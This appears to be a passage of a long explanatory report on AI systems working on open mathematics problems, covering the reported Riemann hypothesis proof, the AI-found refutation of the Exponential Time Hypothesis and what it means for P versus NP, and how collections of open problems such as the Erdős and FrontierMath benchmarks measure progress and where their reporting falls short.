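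This is the recollection of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it fits what else is known. He could describe the early ideas in detail, but for some later parts he paraphrased Claude's summary and warned that it might make no sense. He is unlikely to have supplied mathematics he did not yet understand. He also thanked many colleagues without saying what each had contributed, so some of the help may have come from other people.

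It is harder to say what would have happened without Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), thought Alpöge had proved better than perhaps anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari couldn't tell how much was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing power, but he was sure both mattered. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof in a vast library. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison left out Alpöge's own contribution, and admitted he did not know how to judge the achievement.

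Claude had failed at the same problem in August with a different person guiding it. The two attempts are only roughly comparable, because Alpöge may have had a newer model in the autumn and certainly had OpenAI's October papers. It is therefore impossible to tell from this comparison how much his guidance helped.

The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He thought Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional sense, and that others could now start trying to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

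### Alessandro Masullo's manuscript

The human-written draft that Conrad had been checking takes a very different approach. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, completed a doctorate under Conrad in 2019 and had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for years. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026) that the plan had been to spend about another year on the writing and have more people check the draft before announcing it. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) explains that Alpöge's news brought forward the release of the 940-page manuscript.

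Readers soon reported errors, but these alone did not show that the proof had failed, because long drafts often contain mistakes that the author can repair. Calegari gave little weight to the AI-written criticisms people sent him, since ChatGPT often makes easily fixed errors sound serious. He was still doubtful about the proof on his Persiflage blog, partly because of second-hand reports of earlier claims by Masullo, though he had never met Masullo and told readers to be wary of those reports. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo had said by 25 November that the manuscript was far from ready and had several problems.

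So it does not yet count as a second proof, and it is not good evidence that mathematicians working without AI were about to prove the hypothesis anyway. If Masullo repairs the argument, people will have a proof that takes a different route and that its author can explain.

### What outsiders still cannot know

OpenAI's figure of 130 billion tokens includes only what the agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes, not what they read or the compute used to train the model. No comparable figure exists for the Riemann proof. Forty-one days of one person working with Claude might have used less compute than OpenAI's 88 hours or far more, depending on how many copies of Claude were running.

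The number of failed attempts is also unclear, which matters because a model that succeeds once in two attempts is much more capable than one that succeeds once in two hundred. OpenAI named the Millennium problems it tried, but did not say how many groups worked on each or how many found nothing useful. Anthropic disclosed its unsuccessful attempt in August, perhaps because it produced a result worth publishing. If other people at the company tried the Riemann hypothesis between August and November and failed, they would have had no similar reason to announce it.

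The value of expert guidance is the hardest of the three for outsiders to judge. OpenAI says it offered to let Alpöge and Buckmaster see all its prompts. Those prompts would show which ideas came from people, as would the full record of Alpöge's conversations with Claude for the Riemann proof, but neither would show whether the models could have succeeded without those ideas.

For that, someone would have to run the same models again with less help, for instance by giving them only the problem statement or by having a person with no background in number theory guide them. The experiment would have to use the September and November versions without internet access, because both proofs are now public and a later model may have seen them in its training data.

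## P versus NP: results short of an answer, and what an answer would show

P versus NP was one of the problems that OpenAI's agents failed to solve in September. In October, AI systems at two companies disproved a stronger conjecture about satisfiability puzzles, and one system did so with no human input. Whether P equals NP is still open, and most of the work needed to answer it remains.

### Why the problem has resisted

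Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT since Cook's theorem of 1971, and nobody has proved that none exists. A recent journal article claimed to prove this, but Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article fell far short of a proof because it made an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms for satisfiability.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, also know why several natural approaches fail. They have proved theorems, called barriers, that each rule out a whole family of proofs.

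The oldest barrier is relativisation. Suppose every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from NP with others. An argument that does not depend on how programs work internally holds whichever oracle they consult, so it cannot prove either answer.

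Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier in 1994. One way to prove that a function is hard to compute is to find a property that it has and every easy function lacks. In the proofs people had found, the property was quick to test for, and most random functions had it too. Razborov and Rudich showed that a proof of this kind strong enough to separate P from NP would give a quick way to tell true randomness from the imitation randomness used in encryption. It would therefore break codes that most experts believe are secure. If some problems are as hard as people think, their hardness prevents this kind of proof from working. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that P versus NP has "a strange, self-referential character" for this reason.

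By 2008, researchers had got past relativisation for some other questions by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials. That year, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique was not enough for P versus NP, a barrier they called algebrisation. They extended each oracle so that it also answers questions about related polynomials. The polynomial arguments still work with these extended oracles, but P equals NP with some of them and not with others, so such arguments cannot settle the question.

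The barriers apply to AI systems as much as to people, but they do not make a proof impossible. Some known arguments avoid all three, though they prove only much weaker statements. Ryan Williams, now at MIT and one of the two critics above, found a famous one in 2010. He used a slightly faster algorithm for one kind of satisfiability puzzle to prove that certain other problems are hard. So faster algorithms can also help people who hope to show that P differs from NP.

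### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more definite conjecture than "P differs from NP". According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles with $n$ variables (the letters in Cook's example). A stronger version, SETH, covers puzzles with more conditions per line. Under SETH, as the lines get longer, the growth rate of the best possible method's step count gets arbitrarily close to that of trying all $2^n$ combinations.

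ETH implies that P differs from NP, because $2^{cn}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial. The converse doesn't follow, because P could differ from NP even if 3-SAT needed somewhat fewer steps than ETH requires.

On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that ETH is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation within about a day. Lance Fortnow explained the result that week in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For any fixed number of conditions to a line, the new method counts all the solutions of a puzzle in about

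$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. For any $c$ one might choose, this is below $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough, so ETH is false, and SETH falls with it because SETH implies ETH. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute both.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's method turns the puzzle into $K$ tables of numbers. Each pair of tables has to agree on a string of bits. Trying every combination of strings would be far too slow, so the algorithm rewrites many of the agreement tests as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted, that cancel to give the right total. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged ones.

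Each round of this squares $K$ and multiplies the exponent by about $1/\sqrt2$. Ignoring constants and starting from $K=2$, ten rounds give $K=2^{1024}$ and reduce the exponent to $(1/\sqrt2)^{10} = 1/32$ of its original size. The $\sqrt{\log n}$ comes from this relationship, since 32 is the square root of 1,024. The saving arrives slowly because halving the exponent takes two rounds, which raises the number of tables to its fourth power.

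Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 9,000 times as many. The 3-SAT work comes much closer to testing what a model can do alone than the Navier–Stokes or Riemann work does, although Anthropic did not say how many other runs had failed. The reference list in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's first draft to 17 October. Because two companies' models reached the same bound at nearly the same time, it was probably within reach of that month's best models rather than a lucky find by one company.

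People understood this result much sooner than the Riemann proof. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams to lead the checking and explaining, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the refuted hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. They received no pay and signed no confidentiality agreement. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a weaker bound. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with one they called elementary, which the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) covered on his blog in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

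### Below every exponential, above every polynomial

A polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log_2 n}$. So a method runs in polynomial time only if its running time, written as a power of 2, has an exponent that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of $\log n$. The exponent in the new bound grows almost as fast as $n$. The table compares the new bound with $n^{100}$, a polynomial far too large to be useful, setting the hidden constant to 1 and taking logarithms to base 2.

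| Variables $n$ | Steps for $n^{100}$ | Steps under the new bound | New exponent as a share of $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | $2^{1{,}600}$ | $2^{65{,}536}$ | 100% |
| $2^{64}$ | $2^{6{,}400}$ | about $2^{1.4\times10^{19}}$ | 75% |
| $2^{256}$ | $2^{25{,}600}$ | about $2^{5.8\times10^{76}}$ | 50% |
| $2^{1{,}024}$ | $2^{102{,}400}$ | about $2^{5.6\times10^{307}}$ | 31% |

The share in the last column eventually falls below any positive number, which is enough to refute ETH. But the gap between the two middle columns keeps widening, and the same would happen with $n^{1000}$ in place of $n^{100}$.

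The real constants are worse than 1. For puzzles with as many lines as variables, Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's algorithm as published would beat the best earlier methods only on those with at least about $2^{33858}$ lines. Proved improvements lower this to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and lines, so it too is useful only on puzzles too large for any computer to store.

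Several advances still separate the new bound from P = NP. The next would be a method that takes $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps. At $n = 2^{1024}$, its exponent would be less than a thousandth of $n$, compared with 31% under the new bound. In 1990, nine years before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no method takes only $2^{n^c}$ steps for any constant $c < 1$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is consistent with the new algorithms. A method that took $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would refute it, but would still be far slower than polynomial time. Reaching P = NP would require reducing the exponent further, until it was proportional to $\log n$.

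The Satisfiability Hypothesis could also be refuted, since it is much the same kind of guess as ETH. Majdoddin proved, however, that one restricted family of algorithms, similar in design to Anthropic's, cannot refute it. Brunner and colleagues include a "line of succession" of weaker hypotheses in case it fails.

### What the refutation changed

Researchers had used ETH to prove limits on how fast algorithms for hundreds of other problems could be. One such problem is finding a round trip through every town on a map where no roads cross. Under ETH, no method could solve it in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps, where the exponent becomes negligible next to $\sqrt n$. That argument no longer works, but the conclusion may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that the Satisfiability Hypothesis gives nearly the same limit, ruling out an exponent of $n^{0.49}$, and that most such results survive with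 similarly small changes. They contrast this with a *Wired* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

The new algorithm also helps less with other problems in NP than one might expect. They can all be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation often adds variables. For example, the best direct method for finding the shortest route through 100 cities takes roughly $2^{100}$ steps. A natural translation into 3-SAT has a variable for each pairing of a city with a place in the route, or 10,000 in all. Even a 3-SAT method that took only $2^{n/10}$ steps for $n$ variables would then take $2^{1000}$ steps.

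A much smaller increase is enough to cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be connected, such as choosing a set of towns with roads linking them all. A natural translation of that condition needs about $n\log n$ variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of about $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is worse than $n$. The new method does carry over to some well-known problems, including vertex cover, where the goal is to find a small set of towns that touches every road. According to Computational Complexity, fast enough algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps, with an exponent smaller than every fixed power of $n$, and the October result is far from that.

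### Two hypotheses about problems already in P

Three weeks before the ETH announcements, AI had helped refute two similar hypotheses about much easier problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of $n$ points. Simple methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps respectively, so both are in P.

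Researchers had long assumed that nobody could lower those powers at all. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) called the assumption about 3SUM central to the field as recently as February. *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (Abboud, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) states the corresponding assumption for shortest paths. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT co-wrote both papers.

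On 5 October she and Josh Alman refuted the two assumptions, lowering the powers to 1.9992 and 2.9995. She wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, the new power in 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. It would halve the steps only for a list of about $2^{1250}$ numbers. Like the refutation of ETH, this result shows what is possible in principle.

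Both October results are also algorithms. The systems found methods that experts had thought did not exist. A system that proved P differs from NP would have to show that a method does not exist, and success at finding algorithms is weak evidence of that ability. The results do show why such a proof is hard to write. A September proof that claimed to cover every possible method for 3-SAT would have had to cover the one found in October, before anyone had seen it.

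### If P differs from NP

A proof that P differs from NP would show extraordinary ability, but it would add almost nothing to what an AI system can do. People already design software and codes on the assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution method, so proving that assumption would not make the system better at factoring numbers or planning routes.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that codes are safe. It would mean that every fast method fails on some puzzles, but a code needs nearly all of its keys to be hard to find. For the same reason, the proof would not limit AI much in practice. According to lecture notes from MIT, satisfiability is often easy to solve in practice, even though some puzzles take exponential time. The AI systems of 2026 found long proofs without any fast general method for finding them, and they could continue to do so.

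The ideas in the proof might be useful in their own right. New ways of showing that problems are hard could lead, for instance, to provably secure codes. But that would take further work, which people could do as well as machines.

### If P equals NP

A practical algorithm for satisfiability could break widely used encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring numbers about 2,048 bits long. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the school method takes about a million products of single bits, plus the additions. One can write these operations as a satisfiability puzzle with perhaps six million variables, in which the product is fixed and the two factors are unknown, so solving it reveals them.

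How much this matters depends on the exponent:

- With $n^2$ steps, an ordinary computer doing a billion steps a second would break the code in 10 hours.
- With $n^3$ steps, it would need almost 7,000 years, but a supercomputer a billion times faster would take under four minutes.
- With $n^{10}$ steps, that supercomputer would need more than $10^{49}$ seconds, so the code would be safe.

The first two would also break most other encryption, since checking a guessed key is quick. They wouldn't break the one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message, because for every message of that length, some key would decrypt the ciphertext to it.

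The same algorithm could look for proofs, as Gödel anticipated in his letter. A reader commented on Snider's *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) that an AI with a constructive proof of P = NP would soon solve every other Millennium problem, and every mathematical problem with a checkable proof. That is true only if the exponent in the algorithm's running time is low and the proof is reasonably short. The puzzle has to encode the work of checking the proof as well as the proof. If checking takes a trillion steps, about a quarter of an hour on one processor, the puzzle has at least a trillion variables. An $n^2$ method would then take $10^{24}$ steps, or 12 days on the supercomputer. An $n^3$ method would take more than 30 billion years.

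Within those limits, such an algorithm would be very powerful. It would work on any task where a good answer is quick to recognise, including tasks outside mathematics such as designing a circuit or finding the smallest program that reproduces a set of data. Finding one would make an AI system far more capable.

A proof that P equals NP might show only that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability exists, without identifying it. We would then already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs every possible program side by side, giving shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they produce. If some program solves satisfiability quickly, Levin's search finds each solution almost as quickly, apart from a constant factor. But if the fast program is 10,000 bits long, that factor is about $2^{10000}$, which makes the method useless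 in practice. An explicit algorithm that took $n^{100}$ steps would be useless too. Either result would settle P versus NP without giving anyone a practical way to break codes or find proofs.

### What P versus NP can measure

For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude could start from Stepanov's method for a simpler version. Nobody has a comparable starting point for P versus NP. Mathematicians can show that some very restricted kinds of program cannot solve some problems, but the barriers explain why those arguments do not extend to all programs.

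A proof that P differs from NP would be a better test of originality than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Theorems rule out large families of familiar arguments for separating P from NP, so a system could not succeed by using one of those arguments with more time or computing power. People also expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new ideas, but that is a judgement that could be wrong. Even for P versus NP, novelty is not quite guaranteed, because the natural proofs barrier depends on an unproved assumption about encryption.

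A proof that P equals NP would be harder to interpret than a proof that they differ. The solution might be a remarkable insight, or an algorithm that turned up in a very large search and happened to work. If the algorithm were practical, the later achievements of the model that found it would owe much to the algorithm, so they would no longer be a fair measure of the model itself.

An AI system's failure to solve P versus NP is much less informative than a success would be. No person has solved the problem, so a system that fails may still be better than every mathematician. The shortest proof might also be too long for any system to find, or the usual axioms might not settle the question. Continued failure would show that no easy proof is within reach of the methods tried, but only if people know how hard the systems tried. OpenAI's attempt may not show even this, because the company moved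 agents away from P versus NP in September once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

An AI system's failure to settle P versus NP should not reassure anyone, because a system can write software, find security holes and do most kinds of research without settling it. The models of 2026 did all of these while the problem was open. A failure can also go out of date within months, as Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis did.

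## Collections of open problems as benchmarks

A single famous problem is a poor measure of progress because an AI system either solves it or doesn't, which gives no way to compare the systems that fail. A collection of open problems gives a graded measure. If one model solves 3 problems out of 100 and its successor solves 20, the successor is probably better at mathematics, even if neither solves the hardest problems. Collections differ in who chose the problems, how people check the solutions, and how much outsiders can learn about the failed attempts.

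### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some with cash prizes. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Bloom's list includes everything Erdős asked, from central questions in number theory to forgotten curiosities, and was not designed as a test. Solutions are usually ordinary written proofs that experts have to read, though more and more come with Lean code. "Open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had actually found existing papers that solved them, which is useful but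 a different ability from proving something new. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls that Weil deleted the post after a backlash.

Seven months later, on 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a new result, an internal model's disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture. The problem is to place $n$ dots on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make 8 such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. Large square grids have nearly $2n$ pairs. Erdős scaled a grid so that the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Precisely, for every $c>0$, the number of pairs should stay below $n^{1+c}$ once $n$ is large enough. The disproof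 means that, for some fixed $c>0$, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many dots with at least $n^{1+c}$ pairs.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". Avigad and colleagues, who are critical of much of what AI companies publish, consider it good work because it added to people's understanding and other mathematicians built on it. OpenAI said it had tried the model, which it described as general-purpose, on "a collection of Erdős problems". Outsiders can't calculate a solve rate without knowing how many problems were in that collection.

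### Sixty-eight problems under fixed conditions

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained about evidence of this kind: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often omit the cost, that the amount of human guidance is unclear, and that part of a solution may already be in the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) responded with a benchmark run under controlled conditions.

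Bloom picked the open Erdős problems he considered the most interesting and difficult, and included only those whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, each stated in Lean. An AI system has to prove or disprove the statement, and Comparator, the tool that later helped to check the Riemann proof, verifies the answer. Each system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

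A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models in the test, two older ones from OpenAI and versions 5 and 5.1 of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none.

Astra also disproved the first problem on Bloom's website, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of $2^n$. The disproof did not count towards the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The testers had originally calculated the cost at an older model's rates because OpenAI had not yet published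 Astra's prices.

A score of 3% against 0% is weak evidence on its own, because a model that solves 3% of such problems on average would still score zero on a list of 68 about one time in eight. Epoch AI's further attempts outside the official test are better evidence. Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, and the four older models had failed on both, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

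Those further attempts had larger budgets and raised the number of conjectures Astra had solved to five. They cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra made between two and five full attempts at each of 56 remaining conjectures and solved none of them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. That is a striking change in two months, given Bloom's estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. The 25% combines everyone's efforts at any cost, so it isn't a score. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

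### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Mathematicians supply problems they have tried and failed to solve. Solving each one requires producing an object that a purpose-built program, called a verifier, can test.

One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of plus and minus ones with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill the grid, but a laptop can check a proposed solution in moments because there are only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

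Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the collection as a "denominator" for AI's contributions, with problems sorted into tiers of significance. In its own tests, Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. A mathematician must confirm any solution before it counts.

The list of problems against which solutions are counted has not been very stable. The first problem on it that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian considered the solution publishable. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) shows that the organization has also removed two problems whose verifiers might have missed correct solutions, and another because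 it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. Each decision may be right, but removing a problem after a system has solved it makes the record hard to interpret. In June, Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the site.

Assigning credit is difficult too. A member of a team that used AI to solve a problem about a symmetry group called $M_{23}$ said it would probably be impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

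Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system might score only 60%. The Erdős benchmark mostly avoids this because a system can prove that a conjecture is false. The benchmark can also include problems that require a general proof, as most open problems do.

### Libraries of formal statements

Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of open problems written in Lean. The library supplied 50 of the 68 statements in the Erdős benchmark. Its contents depend on what contributors have chosen to formalise, not on a judgement of importance. Lean checks any proof that a system submits.

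Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then in the library. It settled nine (2.5%), but the library often has several statements for one problem, and the nine belonged to only seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously solved. For the other three, the agent had settled only some of the parts, a variant, or one of several possible readings of the word "density".

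The Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk maintains a much older list, which tracks which of 100 well-known theorems people have formalised in any proof assistant. For years only Fermat's Last Theorem was missing, until Anthropic's formal proof completed the list in 2026. Mathematicians had already proved all 100 theorems, so completing the list shows skill at writing known proofs in a formal language, not at discovering new ones.

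### First Proof and UQ

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so each has a solution that no model has seen. Eleven mathematicians took the first ten problems from their own research and released them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the contributors solved them. Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried all ten and solved about five.

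For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees judged 39 submissions without knowing which system had written which proof. They assessed correctness, originality, clarity and citations, and could ask for revisions, as journal referees can. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed. Scientific American reports that the best system succeeded on six or seven. That system was built around a ChatGPT model that could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck.

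Unlike Lean, referees can detect a proof that is correct but unreadable, but refereeing takes a lot of work. With two or three referees per submission, the round required 78 to 117 reviews, and testing a new system would require new ones. The problems also lose their main advantage once their solutions are public.

UQ, short for "unsolved questions", covers mathematics and many other subjects, including history and science fiction. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere introduced it in 2025 with 500 unanswered questions from the website network Stack Exchange, favouring those that had attracted a lot of interest. AI models screen the answers, and people then check those that pass. In the original tests, the best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, but some of those answers were wrong. UQ is easy to extend, but its scores are less reliable than those from a benchmark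 in which Lean checks every solution.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's October release, which gave Alpöge a starting point for the Riemann proof, was much larger than any of these collections, with 722 papers on 372 problems. Some counts give 706 papers, a difference too large to be explained by the three papers OpenAI withdrew the next day.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs rather than single unusual objects found by search.

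The best-known result was a partial answer to the Riemann hypothesis. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none in the strip between 0 and 1/8. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Alpöge's proof went much further six weeks later. Another paper announced a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation (such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$), whether it has a solution in fractions.

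*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. The zeta result was an exception and probably took far more computing. These figures make the release better evidence of what the model could do unaided than the Navier–Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents and had help from OpenAI's staff.

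By Kevin Buzzard's count on Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though the code did not always prove the main theorem. The three withdrawn papers had none. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two relied on a construction from that paper. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

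Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but this is not an error rate, because people could not read the rest in a day. The release is also less solid than the count implies because some papers depend on others. For example, the proof about solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers in the release.

This time, after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results amount to a rate of 9.3%, or 5.9% counting only the roughly 234 complete solutions. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate does not mean that the model had got worse, because a list of 4,000 problems can easily include many more hard ones than a shorter list.

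### The missing denominator

Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved 20 open problems, with correct proofs. The announcement would be the same whether the system had tried 25 problems or 2,000. The table shows how much the difference matters if each attempt costs $300.

| | 25 problems tried | 2,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 80% | 1% |
| Expected successes on 10 similar problems | 8 | 0.1 |
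| Cost per solution, including failures | $375 | $30,000 |
| Wrong proofs accepted, if reviewers wrongly accept 1% of attempts | 0.25 | 20 |

A mathematician with a hard problem of their own would want to use the first system, and the second would almost certainly not solve it. The second could still be very valuable to someone who can run thousands of attempts and does not mind which problems it solves.

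The last row applies to proofs that only people have checked. Even careful reviewers sometimes miss a mistake, so a system that had solved nothing could appear to succeed 20 times in 2,000 attempts. A correct Lean statement and a checked proof remove nearly all of this risk, but the system's solve rate would still be unknown.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from a version of Astra. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, for a solve rate of 2%. If that is true, and if failures cost as much as successes, the real cost of each solution was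 50 times what the announcement suggests. There was no official figure, so people had to rely on hearsay.

### Why a problem is still open

Even a known solve rate means little if the problems were easy. A problem's age doesn't show how hard it is, because a problem posed in 1946 may have resisted eighty years of work or received almost no attention. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and turned out to need only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. By contrast, mathematicians had written many papers trying to make progress on the unit-distance conjecture. A benchmark should therefore record how much work people have already put into each problem, as well as its age.

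Novelty is also hard to establish. Someone may have published the answer under another name, as with GPT-5's ten Erdős problems, or proved a theorem that implies it in a few lines. Experts can search the literature before they add a problem to a list, but they can't be sure they have found everything. Once a system solves a problem, the solution will also enter the training data of later models. For the Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. With 17 of 68 solved within about two months, there may soon be too few left for a useful comparison.

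Uneven difficulty makes a simple count misleading. A system that solves twenty forgotten puzzles scores higher than one that solves only the unit-distance problem, although most mathematicians would find the second far more impressive. Sorting problems into tiers helps, but the tiers depend on opinion, and a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a known method. Problems may also be related. Seven of Bloom's 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom thinks it would be surprising if a single idea solved all seven, but if one did, a system's score could jump by ten percentage points.

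Because the Erdős benchmark requires Lean proofs, a low score may understate a system's ability to find proofs. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary language, but its formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses. A system with a $300 budget could find a correct argument like this one and run out of money before formalising it.

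### What to fix in advance

Most of these faults are avoidable if the people running a test decide four things before it starts, and publish them:

1. The problem list. It should include the exact statement of each problem, what would count as partial success, and how much people have already tried. Nobody should remove a problem because a system solved it.
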